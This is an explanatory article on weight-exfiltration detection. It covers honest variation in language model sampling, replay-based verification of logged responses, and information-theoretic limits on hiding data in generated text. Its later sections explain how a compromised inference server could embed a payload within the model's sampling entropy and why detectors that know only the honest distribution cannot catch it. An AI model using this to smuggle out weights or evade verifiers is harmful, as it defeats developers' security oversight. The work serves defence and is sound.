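# Honest variation in language model responses and the detection of hidden data

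## How a model chooses words, and how a response could carry hidden data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on servers in data centres and send their responses over the internet. An attacker who took control of such a server could smuggle data out in its responses, because the exact wording of an ordinary reply can hold a concealed message. One defence is to run the model again on a trusted machine, with the same inputs, and compare the results. But even honest servers do not return exactly the same words every time. To judge whether a response is suspicious, a defender first has to know how far an honest response can differ from its recomputation, and how much data an attacker could hide within that difference.

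### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To continue a text, the model uses everything written so far to compute a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The server turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next position.

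The formula that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
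|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| full | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| early | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1, the response continues with "late" about two times in three. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and at zero the server always picks the token with the highest logit.

A server can also discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. Top-k filtering keeps the *k* tokens with the highest logits. With *k* = 2, "early" drops out and the other two split the probability 73% to 27%. Top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At temperature 1, "late" and "full" together reach 91%, so *p* = 0.9 removes "early" and *p* = 0.95 keeps it. Much of the evidence on honest variation comes from two companion papers by overlapping teams, *Verifying LLM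 Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Both use reference text generated at temperature 1 with *k* = 50 and *p* = 0.95.

### How a seed makes the draw repeatable

The draw looks random to a user, but the server computes it with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that behave like random ones. The same seed always gives the same stream. In the version Rinberg and colleagues describe, a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) combines the seed with the position in the response, so each position gets its own draw and anyone who has the seed can recompute it.

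Two methods of turning these numbers into a token are common. Hugging Face's software and Ollama, which many people use to run open models, rely on the inverse probability transform. It takes a single number *u* between 0 and 1 at each position. The sampler lays the token probabilities end to end along that interval and selects the token whose stretch contains *u*. In the example at temperature 1, "late" covers 0 to 0.665, "full" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "early" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 gives "full".

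vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, works with the Gumbel-max trick instead, mainly because it runs faster on graphics processors (GPUs). Here the seed supplies a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the logit, and the token with the highest total wins. If the noise values at temperature 1 are 0.1 for "late", 1.5 for "full" and 0.4 for "early", the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.4, and "full" wins although "late" has the higher logit.

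It is not obvious that this reproduces the softmax probabilities, but it does so exactly. Each noise value follows the Gumbel distribution, which means that the sampler can compute it as $-\ln(-\ln U)$ from a uniform draw $U$ between 0 and 1. Take temperature 1. The quantity $-\ln U$ behaves like the waiting time on a clock that rings at random, once per unit of time on average. The token with the highest total of logit and noise is also the token with the smallest value of $(-\ln U_i)/e^{z_i}$, which is the waiting time on a clock that rings at rate $e^{z_i}$. Among several such clocks, each one rings first with a probability proportional to its rate, and that is the softmax formula. Rinberg and colleagues state the rule with the logarithm of the probability in place of the logit, which at temperature 1 shifts every token's total by the same amount and leaves the winner unchanged. (Their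 printed pseudocode leaves the logarithm out. That would give different probabilities, so it is presumably a slip.)

With either sampler, the same logits, settings and seed give the same token, so a second machine can check a choice that seemed random.

### Hidden data in ordinary text

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Here the content is a model's response, and the payload is the hidden data in a tampered response. A customer who reads that response sees a normal answer.

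A defender cares about the rate of hidden data, measured in bits per token. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. If a compromised server could send either of two tokens at some position without arousing suspicion, that position could carry at most one bit. With N acceptable tokens, the limit is $\log_2 N$ bits. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 17 bits, although text that drew freely on the whole vocabulary would be gibberish.

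Defenders worry most about one payload, the model's own weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. A thief who has them can run the model privately, without the developer's safeguards. Their size helps the defender. A model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take about 56 million responses of 500 tokens even at the impossible rate of 17 bits per token, and 960 million at one bit per token.

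AI companies have begun to use the large size of model weights to help protect them from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Slowing a large transfer gives security systems time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. The announcement gives no figure for the limit.

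A bandwidth limit works well on channels that need little capacity, but it is harder to apply to customer responses, because sending them out is the purpose of the service. Rinberg and colleagues say that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. In their example, a service runs a one-terabyte model and has roughly a terabyte of daily traffic. If the payload could fill all of that traffic, a full copy of the weights would leave in about a day.

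A defender can do more about a slow leak than a fast one. A theft spread over many servers could finish before anyone reacts. One that takes weeks gives an incident team a chance to step in, and one that takes years may deliver an obsolete model. A detector can therefore be useful even if it catches no one, provided that avoiding it slows the thief down enough.

### The parties

Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker completely controls the inference server, the machine that runs the model and produces the responses, and can change any response before it leaves. An accomplice outside the data centre poses as a customer, sends prompts and collects the responses. In their most general analysis, the accomplice knows the seed and has a close copy of the model's probabilities, perhaps because the attackers stole a smaller model earlier or trained an imitation on the large model's outputs.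 Real attackers may know less, but a limit that holds against this attacker also holds against them.

On the defender's side, every message between the inference server and the outside world passes through a gateway, which writes it into a trusted log. Each entry records the prompt, the response, the seed, and the exact versions of the model and the code. Nobody can alter an entry later without leaving a trace. A separate machine, the verifier, holds a trusted copy of the model and checks a random sample of the entries, so that nobody on the inference server can tell which responses will be checked. When a discrepancy is large enough, the security team investigates.

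This arrangement covers only data sent out in the text of responses. It assumes that the attacker cannot signal through the timing of messages or steal a disk, that the log is complete, and that the attacker cannot influence the seeds. It also detects only differences from what the model would honestly have written. If a model gave away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, the trusted copy would write the same text and the check would not detect the leak.

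### Replay

To check a logged response, the trusted verifier replays it, which means recomputing it with the same prompt, model and seed. The simplest kind of replay generates the response again from the start and compares the two texts, but this fails once they differ anywhere, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the server sent "late" and the verifier's run produces "full". The server's text may continue with snow on the line and the verifier's with commuters. Nearly every later token will differ, and those hundreds of differences don't show whether the rest of the response was honest.

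The verifier avoids this by feeding the model the prompt and the served response together. A model can process existing text in a single parallel pass, called prefill, which yields the logits for every position. At each position, the verifier applies the recorded temperature and filters, recomputes the random draws from the seed, and finds the token that the seed should have produced, called the prescribed token. If the served token differs from the prescribed token, the position counts as a token mismatch.

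Each prescribed token therefore depends on the text that the server has already sent, including any token that the verifier would not have chosen. This is the right comparison because an honest server also chooses each token based on the tokens it has already sent. A stray "late" then counts as one mismatch, and the verifier judges the next position separately.

Prefill is also faster than generation. When a model writes new text, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the hardware spends much of its time fetching data from memory. When a model processes finished text, it can handle many tokens together, which keeps the hardware busy. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times, while Rinberg and colleagues give a range that reaches ten.

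One stricter way to check a computation is a zero-knowledge proof, with which a server could prove mathematically that it ran the model correctly, without the verifier repeating the work. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token to produce such a proof for a model of 7 billion weights, which is too slow for a live service. In other schemes, the server sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, and the verifier compares it with its own. The verifier can then confirm that the right model processed the text, but not that the sampler chose it. A server could write any text, run the model over it and submit a valid record. Replay with the seed addresses this by testing the choice of each token.

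The verifier's sampler has to copy the original exactly for this to work. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, which skips the random draw when filtering leaves only one token. A verifier that makes the draw anyway will be one step ahead in the random stream from then on.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a prototype of this kind in an update of 19 October 2026. The prototype runs on the company's live service and checks that responses come from a specific set of model weights. While building it, the company also began cryptographically signing all of its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless integrity fault.

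### When honest replays disagree

If honest replays always matched, detection would be easy. A single token mismatch would prove that something had gone wrong, and a server could not hide a payload without causing one.

Honest replays do not always match. The seed fixes the random draws, but the logits result from billions of arithmetic operations with rounded numbers, and two machines can round differently. This usually doesn't change which word is selected, but it can. Suppose the draw in the train example is 0.665. One machine computes a logit of exactly 2 for "late", so the stretch for "late" ends at 0.6652 and the draw selects "late". Another machine computes 1.998, so the stretch ends at 0.6648 and the same draw selects "full".

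In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched between server and verifier, and where they differed there were typically only two or three candidates. A mismatch rate of just under 2% still produces almost ten mismatches in an honest response of 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues call such differences between honestly generated outputs "valid non-determinism". A mismatch could be a rounding difference or part of a payload. To tell them apart, the verifier needs to know which tokens an honest server could have sent at that position and how often it would have sent them.

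## What counts as honest variation

Two honest servers can answer the same prompt differently for three reasons, and people often call all of them non-determinism. The sampler may have used different random draws, as its designers intended. Rounding may have produced numerical noise, which occurs even with the same seed. Or the servers may be configured differently, for example with different software settings or a compressed copy of the model.

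Random sampling causes most of the variety that users notice. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice usually gets differently worded answers, because the server uses a new seed the second time. Replay removes this variation by reusing the logged seed.

Differences in configuration are more systematic. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where the sampler makes no random draw, and compared the answers with those from their own copy of the model. Silicon Flow's answers diverged about as much as those of an 8-bit copy, in which each number takes up half the usual space, and the company advertises an 8-bit version. The answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further. Both services put prompts into an older template with an older system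 prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), which probably explains much of the gap. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with these services. Unlike noise, though, an old template affects every conversation, and its effect would disappear if the verifier used the same template.

Rinberg and colleagues define valid non-determinism with the seed held fixed, which excludes random sampling. Numerical noise clearly counts. Differences in configuration are harder to classify. Two servers with different types of GPU have different configurations, but their results differ through rounding, which is a form of numerical noise.

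### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which means a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. With three significant digits, a computer can hold 1,000 or 1,010 but nothing in between. Suppose it has to add 1,000, 4 and 4, and rounds after every step:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

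$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

In the first line, each 4 is small enough to be rounded away. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to change the result. The exact answer is 1,008, so the first result is slightly too low and the second slightly too high.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. Eight numbers whose true total is zero produce 102 different totals when added in thousands of random orders.

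Real models use binary formats, some of them not much more precise than the example. The reference servers of Karvonen and colleagues store weights and intermediate results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. GPUs usually keep more digits while adding and round only at the end, which keeps the errors small. But each logit comes from a long chain of sums. Matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products at a time, and attention (which draws on the earlier tokens) and normalisation (which rescales the results) also involve long sums. A rounding difference in an early layer passes into every layer after it.

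### Why the order changes

A GPU carries out each of these operations with a small program called a kernel, which divides the additions among many cores. In some kernels, each core adds its share to the total as it finishes, so the order of the additions is unpredictable. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels that compute a language model's logits generally don't work this way, although unpredictable ordering is a common explanation for the noise. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

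According to the lab, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server groups requests from different customers into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core adds up whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and combines the subtotals. This groups the same numbers differently, as in the example with the two 4s. To show the effect, the lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although repeating either calculation gave exactly the same result each time.

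A server that received the same set of requests again would therefore give the same answers. But customers cannot control who else is using the service. The same prompt may share a batch with a few other requests at night and many more at midday, so its logits will differ slightly. The verifier also cannot reconstruct the batch, because the log entry does not record it.

Other engineers have accepted this diagnosis. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on another widely used serving program, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. It relies on the lab's article for this claim and does not test it separately. Rinberg and colleagues agree that batch size is the most common cause. They also list asynchronous GPU execution, which matters less if the lab is right.

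Replaying a response can itself introduce a difference. When a server generates text, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, and processes each new token against them. The verifier processes the finished text in one pass. Some attention kernels handle stored and new tokens separately, in blocks of a fixed size. In the lab's example, the block size is 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The kernel uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but only four if it processes all 128 together. The numbers are therefore summed in different groups, and the logits can differ even if both machines are identical and have no other work.

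Hardware also affects the order. Different GPU types and software versions often use different kernels. A provider may also split a large model across several GPUs, which each compute part of a sum and then combine their results.

Mixture-of-experts models may amplify the noise. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through a different network. The change in the logits can be much larger than the rounding difference that caused it. Some of these models also limit how many tokens one expert can take from a batch, so the choice of expert can depend directly on other customers' requests.

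### Eighty answers to one question

An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows that these small differences can lead to many different answers to the same prompt. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was zero, so random sampling played no part. The lab still got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

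All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace, and the other 8 with "New York City". Each answer then continued from its own wording, and further splits produced the remaining versions.

The lab then replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. Removing the suspected cause removed the variation, which is good evidence for the diagnosis, but the evidence covers only one model and one prompt. The fix also works only while the hardware and software stay the same.

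### How often honest tokens differ

Measurements of honest variation depend heavily on what researchers count, so the published figures are hard to compare. For example, a set of 1,000 responses contained 80 different answers, but the first 102 tokens were the same in all of them.

Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to GPT-4o-mini, a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. They arranged the responses in a prefix tree, where each node is an opening that at least one response used and its branches are the tokens that came next. About 95% of the nodes had one continuation, about 5% had two and 0.2% had more. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the nodes had one continuation. They attribute the difference to conditions on OpenAI's servers, such as the load. Outsiders cannot see those conditions, so some of the 5% may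 come from requests that reached different hardware or software versions.

The 5% is not the chance that a token differs between two runs. In the Feynman answers, the tree has 103 nodes up to the first split, and one of them (about 1%) has two branches. But only 8 of the 1,000 answers took the second branch, so two answers picked at random would differ at that point 1.6% of the time, or on average at 0.015% of the first 103 tokens. A prefix tree can also understate the variation. Once a branch contains only one response, all of its later nodes have a single continuation because there is no other response to compare it with.

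In a test closer to what a verifier needs, Karvonen and colleagues generated responses to 2,000 prompts on several honest setups and replayed them on one reference setup, an Nvidia H200 GPU running vLLM. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched on every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about 99.9% matched when the server had the same setup as the verifier, 97% when it used a single A100 (an older Nvidia GPU), and 95% when it used Hugging Face's software. Their general figure of more than 98% therefore doesn't hold for every honest setup.

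Even when the researchers deliberately used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, depending on the model. This is because many positions in a text have only one plausible next token, which any seed will produce. A 95% match rate is therefore further from perfect agreement than it sounds.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) gives the most recent figures, which come from replaying 250 honest responses from each of four models. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and each response had at most 512 tokens.

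| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatched | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

(A dense model uses all of its weights for every token.) The token rates and response rates describe the same data, but the response rates are much higher because a response contains hundreds of tokens and one mismatch is enough to put it in the fourth column. Length explains most of the difference between the two dense models' response rates. Their token rates are similar, but Qwen3-32B's responses averaged 447 tokens and Llama-3.2-3B's averaged 209.

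The mismatches are also unevenly distributed. If they fell at random, an average of 4.61 per response would leave about 1% of responses without any, but about a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses had none. Some of those were probably short, and some may have had few positions where the choice was close.

The two mixture-of-experts models had roughly three to four times the token mismatch rate of the dense ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that expert routing may be the cause, but they call this a hypothesis because their four models also differ in family and kernels. Karvonen and colleagues give another reason for caution: on matching hardware, their mixture-of-experts model agreed with its replay more often than either of their dense models did.

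That model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also appears in the table above. Its mismatch rate was about 0.1% in one experiment and 1.65% in the other, a sixteenfold difference. The prompts were different, and the two teams may have used different releases of the model, but the gap is a reason not to treat noise as a fixed property of a model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat it as a property of the model and its serving stack together (the hardware, software and settings that produce the responses), and they recommend measuring it separately for each deployment.

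The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What they counted | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers | 1,000 runs of one prompt with each other | openings with more than one next token | about 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on a local machine | 1,000 runs of one prompt with each other | openings with more than one next token | 0.2% |
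| Three models on several honest setups | responses to 2,000 prompts with their replays | tokens | 0.1% to 5% |
| Four models, one request at a time | responses to 250 prompts with their replays | tokens | 0.40% to 1.75% |
| The same four models | responses to 250 prompts with their replays | responses with at least one mismatch | 41% to 87% |

The replay figures are the relevant ones for a defender, because a verifier also compares a served response with a replay. None of them comes from a busy commercial service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues handled one request at a time, so batch size could hardly change, and Thinking Machines Lab considers such changes the main cause of noise. A server under heavy, changing load might well produce more mismatches.

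### When an honest server looks dishonest

A verifier needs a collection of honest responses to judge which responses look suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues built theirs from several setups that all ran the right model with the right settings. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they had to decide whether to include one of these setups.

The doubtful setup used Hugging Face's software in place of vLLM. It had the same weights, precision and type of GPU as the reference, and the researchers had adapted its sampler to copy vLLM's. The only problem was that its responses deviated at least as much as those from a server with an 8-bit KV cache, which stores intermediate results less precisely to save memory. The researchers had already classed the 8-bit cache as an incorrect configuration, so they left the Hugging Face responses out of the main honest collection for this model and reported them separately.

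Their detailed results show how hard it is to draw this line. The last column below gives the score gap that only one token in a thousand exceeded, excluding the few tokens that the verifier's filters removed. The score gap is how much higher the prescribed token scored than the served token after the random draws, and it is zero when the two tokens match.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B server | Classed as | Tokens that matched | Score gap exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 |
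|---|---|---|---|
| H200, same setup as verifier | honest | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| Four H200s working together | honest | 98% | 0.72 |
| One A100 | honest | 97% | 4.02 |
| H200 with Hugging Face software | left out | 95% | 5.24 |
| H200 with 8-bit cache | incorrect | 96% | 1.80 |
| H200 at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | incorrect | 99% | 0.21 |
| H200 with the wrong seed | incorrect | 85% | 6.70 |

The A100 stayed in the honest collection, although its largest gaps were more than twice those of the 8-bit cache. A rule that excludes any setup as noisy as the 8-bit cache should have excluded the A100 too. The server with the wrong temperature looked more honest than the A100 on both measures. The problem did not arise with the two smaller models, because the Hugging Face responses were as close to their replays as the vLLM responses were to theirs.

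Karvonen and colleagues used two tests of honesty that can conflict. The first is whether the server followed its specification, which in their framework fixes the model, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed but leaves the choice of GPU and software open. The A100 and the Hugging Face server passed this test, and the 8-bit cache did not. The second test is how far the responses moved, and the A100 and the Hugging Face server both failed it.

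They conclude that it is "ultimately up to the end user" whether to accept such differences as noise. That makes sense for a customer who buys access to an open model and wants to know what the seller is running. With weight theft, the same company owns the model, the servers and the verifier, so that company decides. It can approve an 8-bit cache if it wants the savings, and the verifier should then replay with an 8-bit cache too.

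The specification is a better test of a server's honesty than the size of the deviation, because the specification concerns what the server did. The size still matters, because every noisy setup the company approves makes larger deviations look normal, which makes a real attack harder to detect. Unlike an outside customer, the company can therefore accept that the Hugging Face server is honest and still decide not to use it for this model.

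### Bugs

A software bug can also make a server deviate without any attacker. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. Nobody detected it for weeks, while the service put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code.

A bug like this does not count as valid non-determinism, even though nobody intended any harm. In the test that Karvonen and colleagues propose, either the server followed its specification and differs from the replay only by benign noise, or it departed from the specification in some way. A bug is a departure, whatever caused it. Rinberg and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a company can use the same system to find faults and to look for theft. But an alarm shows only that the server did not run as it should have, so someone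 still has to find out why.

Replay won't reveal a bug in code that the server and the verifier share, because the verifier will reproduce the bug and the tokens will match. Such a bug does little to help an attacker hide data, since even a faulty sampler produces one particular token for each seed, and an attacker who sends a different one still causes a mismatch.

A fault that affects only the server causes mismatches, but possibly very few. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a faulty sampler that, for 1% of tokens, chose between the two most likely candidates with equal probability. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99% of the faulty sampler's tokens still matched the replay, compared with 97% for the honest A100, so a defender who only counted matches would have trusted the faulty server more.

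## Why a payload is judged against the honest distribution

A faulty server can score higher than an honest one on a count of matching tokens, so a defender needs a better way to compare responses. Researchers in steganography worked out the theory of such comparisons before language models could write fluent text. One of their main results is that a server that can imitate honest output exactly can hide data in it, and a detector that knows only what honest output usually looks like cannot find the data. How much the server can hide depends on how much honest output varies, which the defender can partly control.

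Theorists often describe the problem with a story that Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1983. Two prison inmates plan an escape, and a warden reads every message they exchange. If he finds a code, he puts both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone doesn't help, because an encrypted message is suspicious. The inmates need messages that look innocent. In weight theft, the compromised server and its outside accomplice are the inmates, and the verifier is the warden.

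### Relative entropy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let $P$ be the honest distribution, which gives the probability that an honest server would send each possible response. Let $Q$ be the same for a server that is hiding a payload. The warden sees a response and has to decide whether it came from $P$ or from $Q$. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

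$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible responses $x$. Each term compares how often the two servers would send $x$, weighted by how often an honest server would send it. The result, in bits, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In the train example, an honest server at temperature 1 continues with "late" 66.5% of the time, "full" 24.5% and "early" 9.0%. Suppose a tampered server picks each word a third of the time. The three terms of the relative entropy are 0.66, −0.11 and −0.17, which sum to 0.38 bits.

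This number limits every possible detector. Let α be the false-positive rate, here the share of honest responses that the detector flags, and β the miss rate, the share of payload-carrying responses that it lets through. A detector reduces each response to one of two answers, flag or pass. Discarding the rest of the information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the relative entropy between the detector's answers is at most the relative entropy between the responses:

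$$\alpha \log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

For a detector that flags 1% of honest responses, the inequality gives these limits:

| Relative entropy (bits) | Largest share of payload-carrying responses it can catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

If a server hiding a payload sends the same responses with the same probabilities as an honest server, a detector flags payload-carrying responses exactly as often as honest ones. It does no better than flagging one response in a hundred at random, and no amount of computing power can improve on this.

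The other rows are upper limits, and the best real detector may fall well short of them. At 0.38 bits, the formula gives a limit of 27% of tampered choices caught, but in the train example the best detector catches only 3.7% from a single word. The frequency of "early" rises most, but honest servers send it 9% of the time, so the detector can flag only one "early" in nine without exceeding its allowed false-positive rate.

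Relative entropy adds up over independent responses. A hundred responses that each contribute 0.01 bits give 1 bit in total, and the limit rises from 2.7% for one response to 53% for the whole set. A small difference can therefore become detectable as responses accumulate, but more responses don't help if the difference is zero.

Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. Cachin averages over honest responses, while Rinberg and colleagues, who also use relative entropy to define secure steganography, average over payload-carrying ones. Both versions are zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a tampered server occasionally sends a response that an honest server never would, Rinberg and colleagues' version becomes infinite, while Cachin's can stay small. The infinite value reflects a detector's ability to flag such a response without risking a false alarm,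 and the small value reflects how long it may have to wait for one to appear.

### Perfect imitation

Cachin showed that secure schemes exist when the honest distribution meets certain conditions, but these conditions don't suit ordinary text. His construction depends on all orderings of the innocent messages being equally likely, as Hopper, von Ahn and Langford point out in the 2009 journal version of their work. In a conversation, each sentence depends on the ones before it.

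The first version of that work, *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, removed this restriction by changing the definition of security. It assumes a warden with limited computing time, as is usual in cryptography, who examines messages and guesses whether they carry hidden data. A scheme is secure if every such warden guesses "hidden data" almost equally often for payload-carrying and honest messages. More precisely, as the secret key gets longer, the difference between the two rates must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

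Researchers have proved that secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern encryption depends on them.

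The proof works by turning a successful warden into a codebreaker. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, which scrambles its input with a secret key so that the output looks random to anyone without the key. Hopper and colleagues built their scheme on such a function and showed that a warden who could recognise its messages could also tell the function's output from true randomness. In the other direction, a scheme that hides the existence of a message also hides its content, so it works as encryption, and secure encryption requires one-way functions. (Hopper and colleagues corrected a small error in one of the constructions in the full version of the 2002 paper, and the journal version proves the result again.)

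The theorem assumes that the sender and the recipient share a secret key. It also assumes that each stretch of honest output is unpredictable enough that no single version of it has a probability of one half or more. A stretch can be as long as necessary, so text with many predictable words still qualifies.

The most demanding assumption is that the sender can draw as many independent honest samples as it needs to continue any given conversation. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions, because the honest source might be a person, who cannot return to the same moment in a conversation and answer afresh. A language model can answer from the same point any number of times, so a compromised inference server comes close to meeting the assumption that seemed least realistic in 2002.

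The warden, by contrast, knows the hiding method in the 2009 version, can look up the honest probability of any sequence of messages, and can choose which messages to hide. The only things the warden doesn't know are the key and whether anything is hidden. The theorem therefore still applies even if a defender builds a more accurate model of ordinary output.

In the basic version, the warden only reads messages. Hopper and colleagues also considered wardens who alter them, but had to limit the alterations, because otherwise the warden could destroy anything hidden by replacing every message with a new honest one. An AI company could do the same by sending customers the trusted machine's responses instead of the server's. That would remove any payload, but the trusted machine would have to generate all of the company's output.

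### The entropy limit

Even a perfectly hidden payload has a maximum size. The limit is the entropy of the honest output, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

$$H(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}$$

The surprisal of $x$ is $\log_2 (1/P(x))$. It is 1 bit for an outcome with probability one half and 2 bits for one with probability one quarter. Entropy is the average surprisal, which is 1.20 bits for the train example.

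The accomplice has to recover the payload from the response, so different payloads need different responses. A response that contains 1.20 bits of unpredictability on average cannot carry more than 1.20 bits of the payload on average. Rinberg and colleagues prove this limit from Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948, which states that nobody can compress data below its entropy without losing some of it. If a response could reliably carry more than its own entropy, it would compress the payload further than the theorem allows.

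This argument limits the payload to the entropy of whatever the server sends. Perfect hiding also requires the server to send the honest distribution, so its output has the honest entropy. A server that used the three words equally often could carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The extra 0.38 bits over the honest entropy equal the relative entropy calculated earlier, so in this case each additional bit of payload gives the defender one bit of evidence.

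Hopper and colleagues prove a tighter limit for methods that have no information about the honest source beyond samples from it. This limit is the min-entropy, the surprisal of the single most likely outcome, which is 0.59 bits in the train example. Suppose the most likely response has an honest probability of 1 in 8, or 3 bits, and such a method is used to hide 4 bits, which allows 16 possible payloads. Each response can stand for only one payload. For at least one payload, the most likely response must then appear no more than 1 time in 16, half its honest rate. A warden who can request that payload repeatedly will notice the shortfall.

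A real defender cannot choose the payload, and a compromised server has full access to the model's probabilities. The defender should therefore plan for the larger figure, the ordinary entropy. Rinberg and colleagues say that existing steganography schemes for language models come close to this figure.

A detector that knows only the ordinary output distribution cannot flag any response that an honest server might plausibly have written with some seed. A server can therefore hide a payload using the model's entire sampling entropy, which is all the unpredictability that random sampling puts into the text.

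When Karvonen and colleagues used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, which is the rate at which two independent draws from the same distribution agree. Average entropy is at least the surprisal of that rate, or 0.23 to 0.40 bits per token. In a 500-token response, that gives a minimum of roughly 117 to 198 bits. The true figure is probably higher. In the train example, two draws agree 51% of the time, which implies at least 0.97 bits, and the actual entropy is 1.20 bits.

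At those rates, sending out the 60 gigabytes of a model with 30 billion weights would take at most 2.4 to 4.1 billion responses. A service that sent a terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, would produce 500 million responses of 500 tokens daily, enough to send out all the weights in five to eight days at most. An incident team might be able to act within a week. But the calculation assumes a detector that enforces the honest distribution perfectly, and real detectors of this kind measure only part of it.

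### Filters for unusual text

The simplest detectors look for text that no ordinary conversation would contain. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits in letters. A syntactic filter similarly uses automatic rules to flag responses that contain long runs of numbers or obvious encodings. It takes almost no compute to run, but Rinberg and colleagues include it only as a first line of defence, because it matches surface patterns and the same data can take many other forms.

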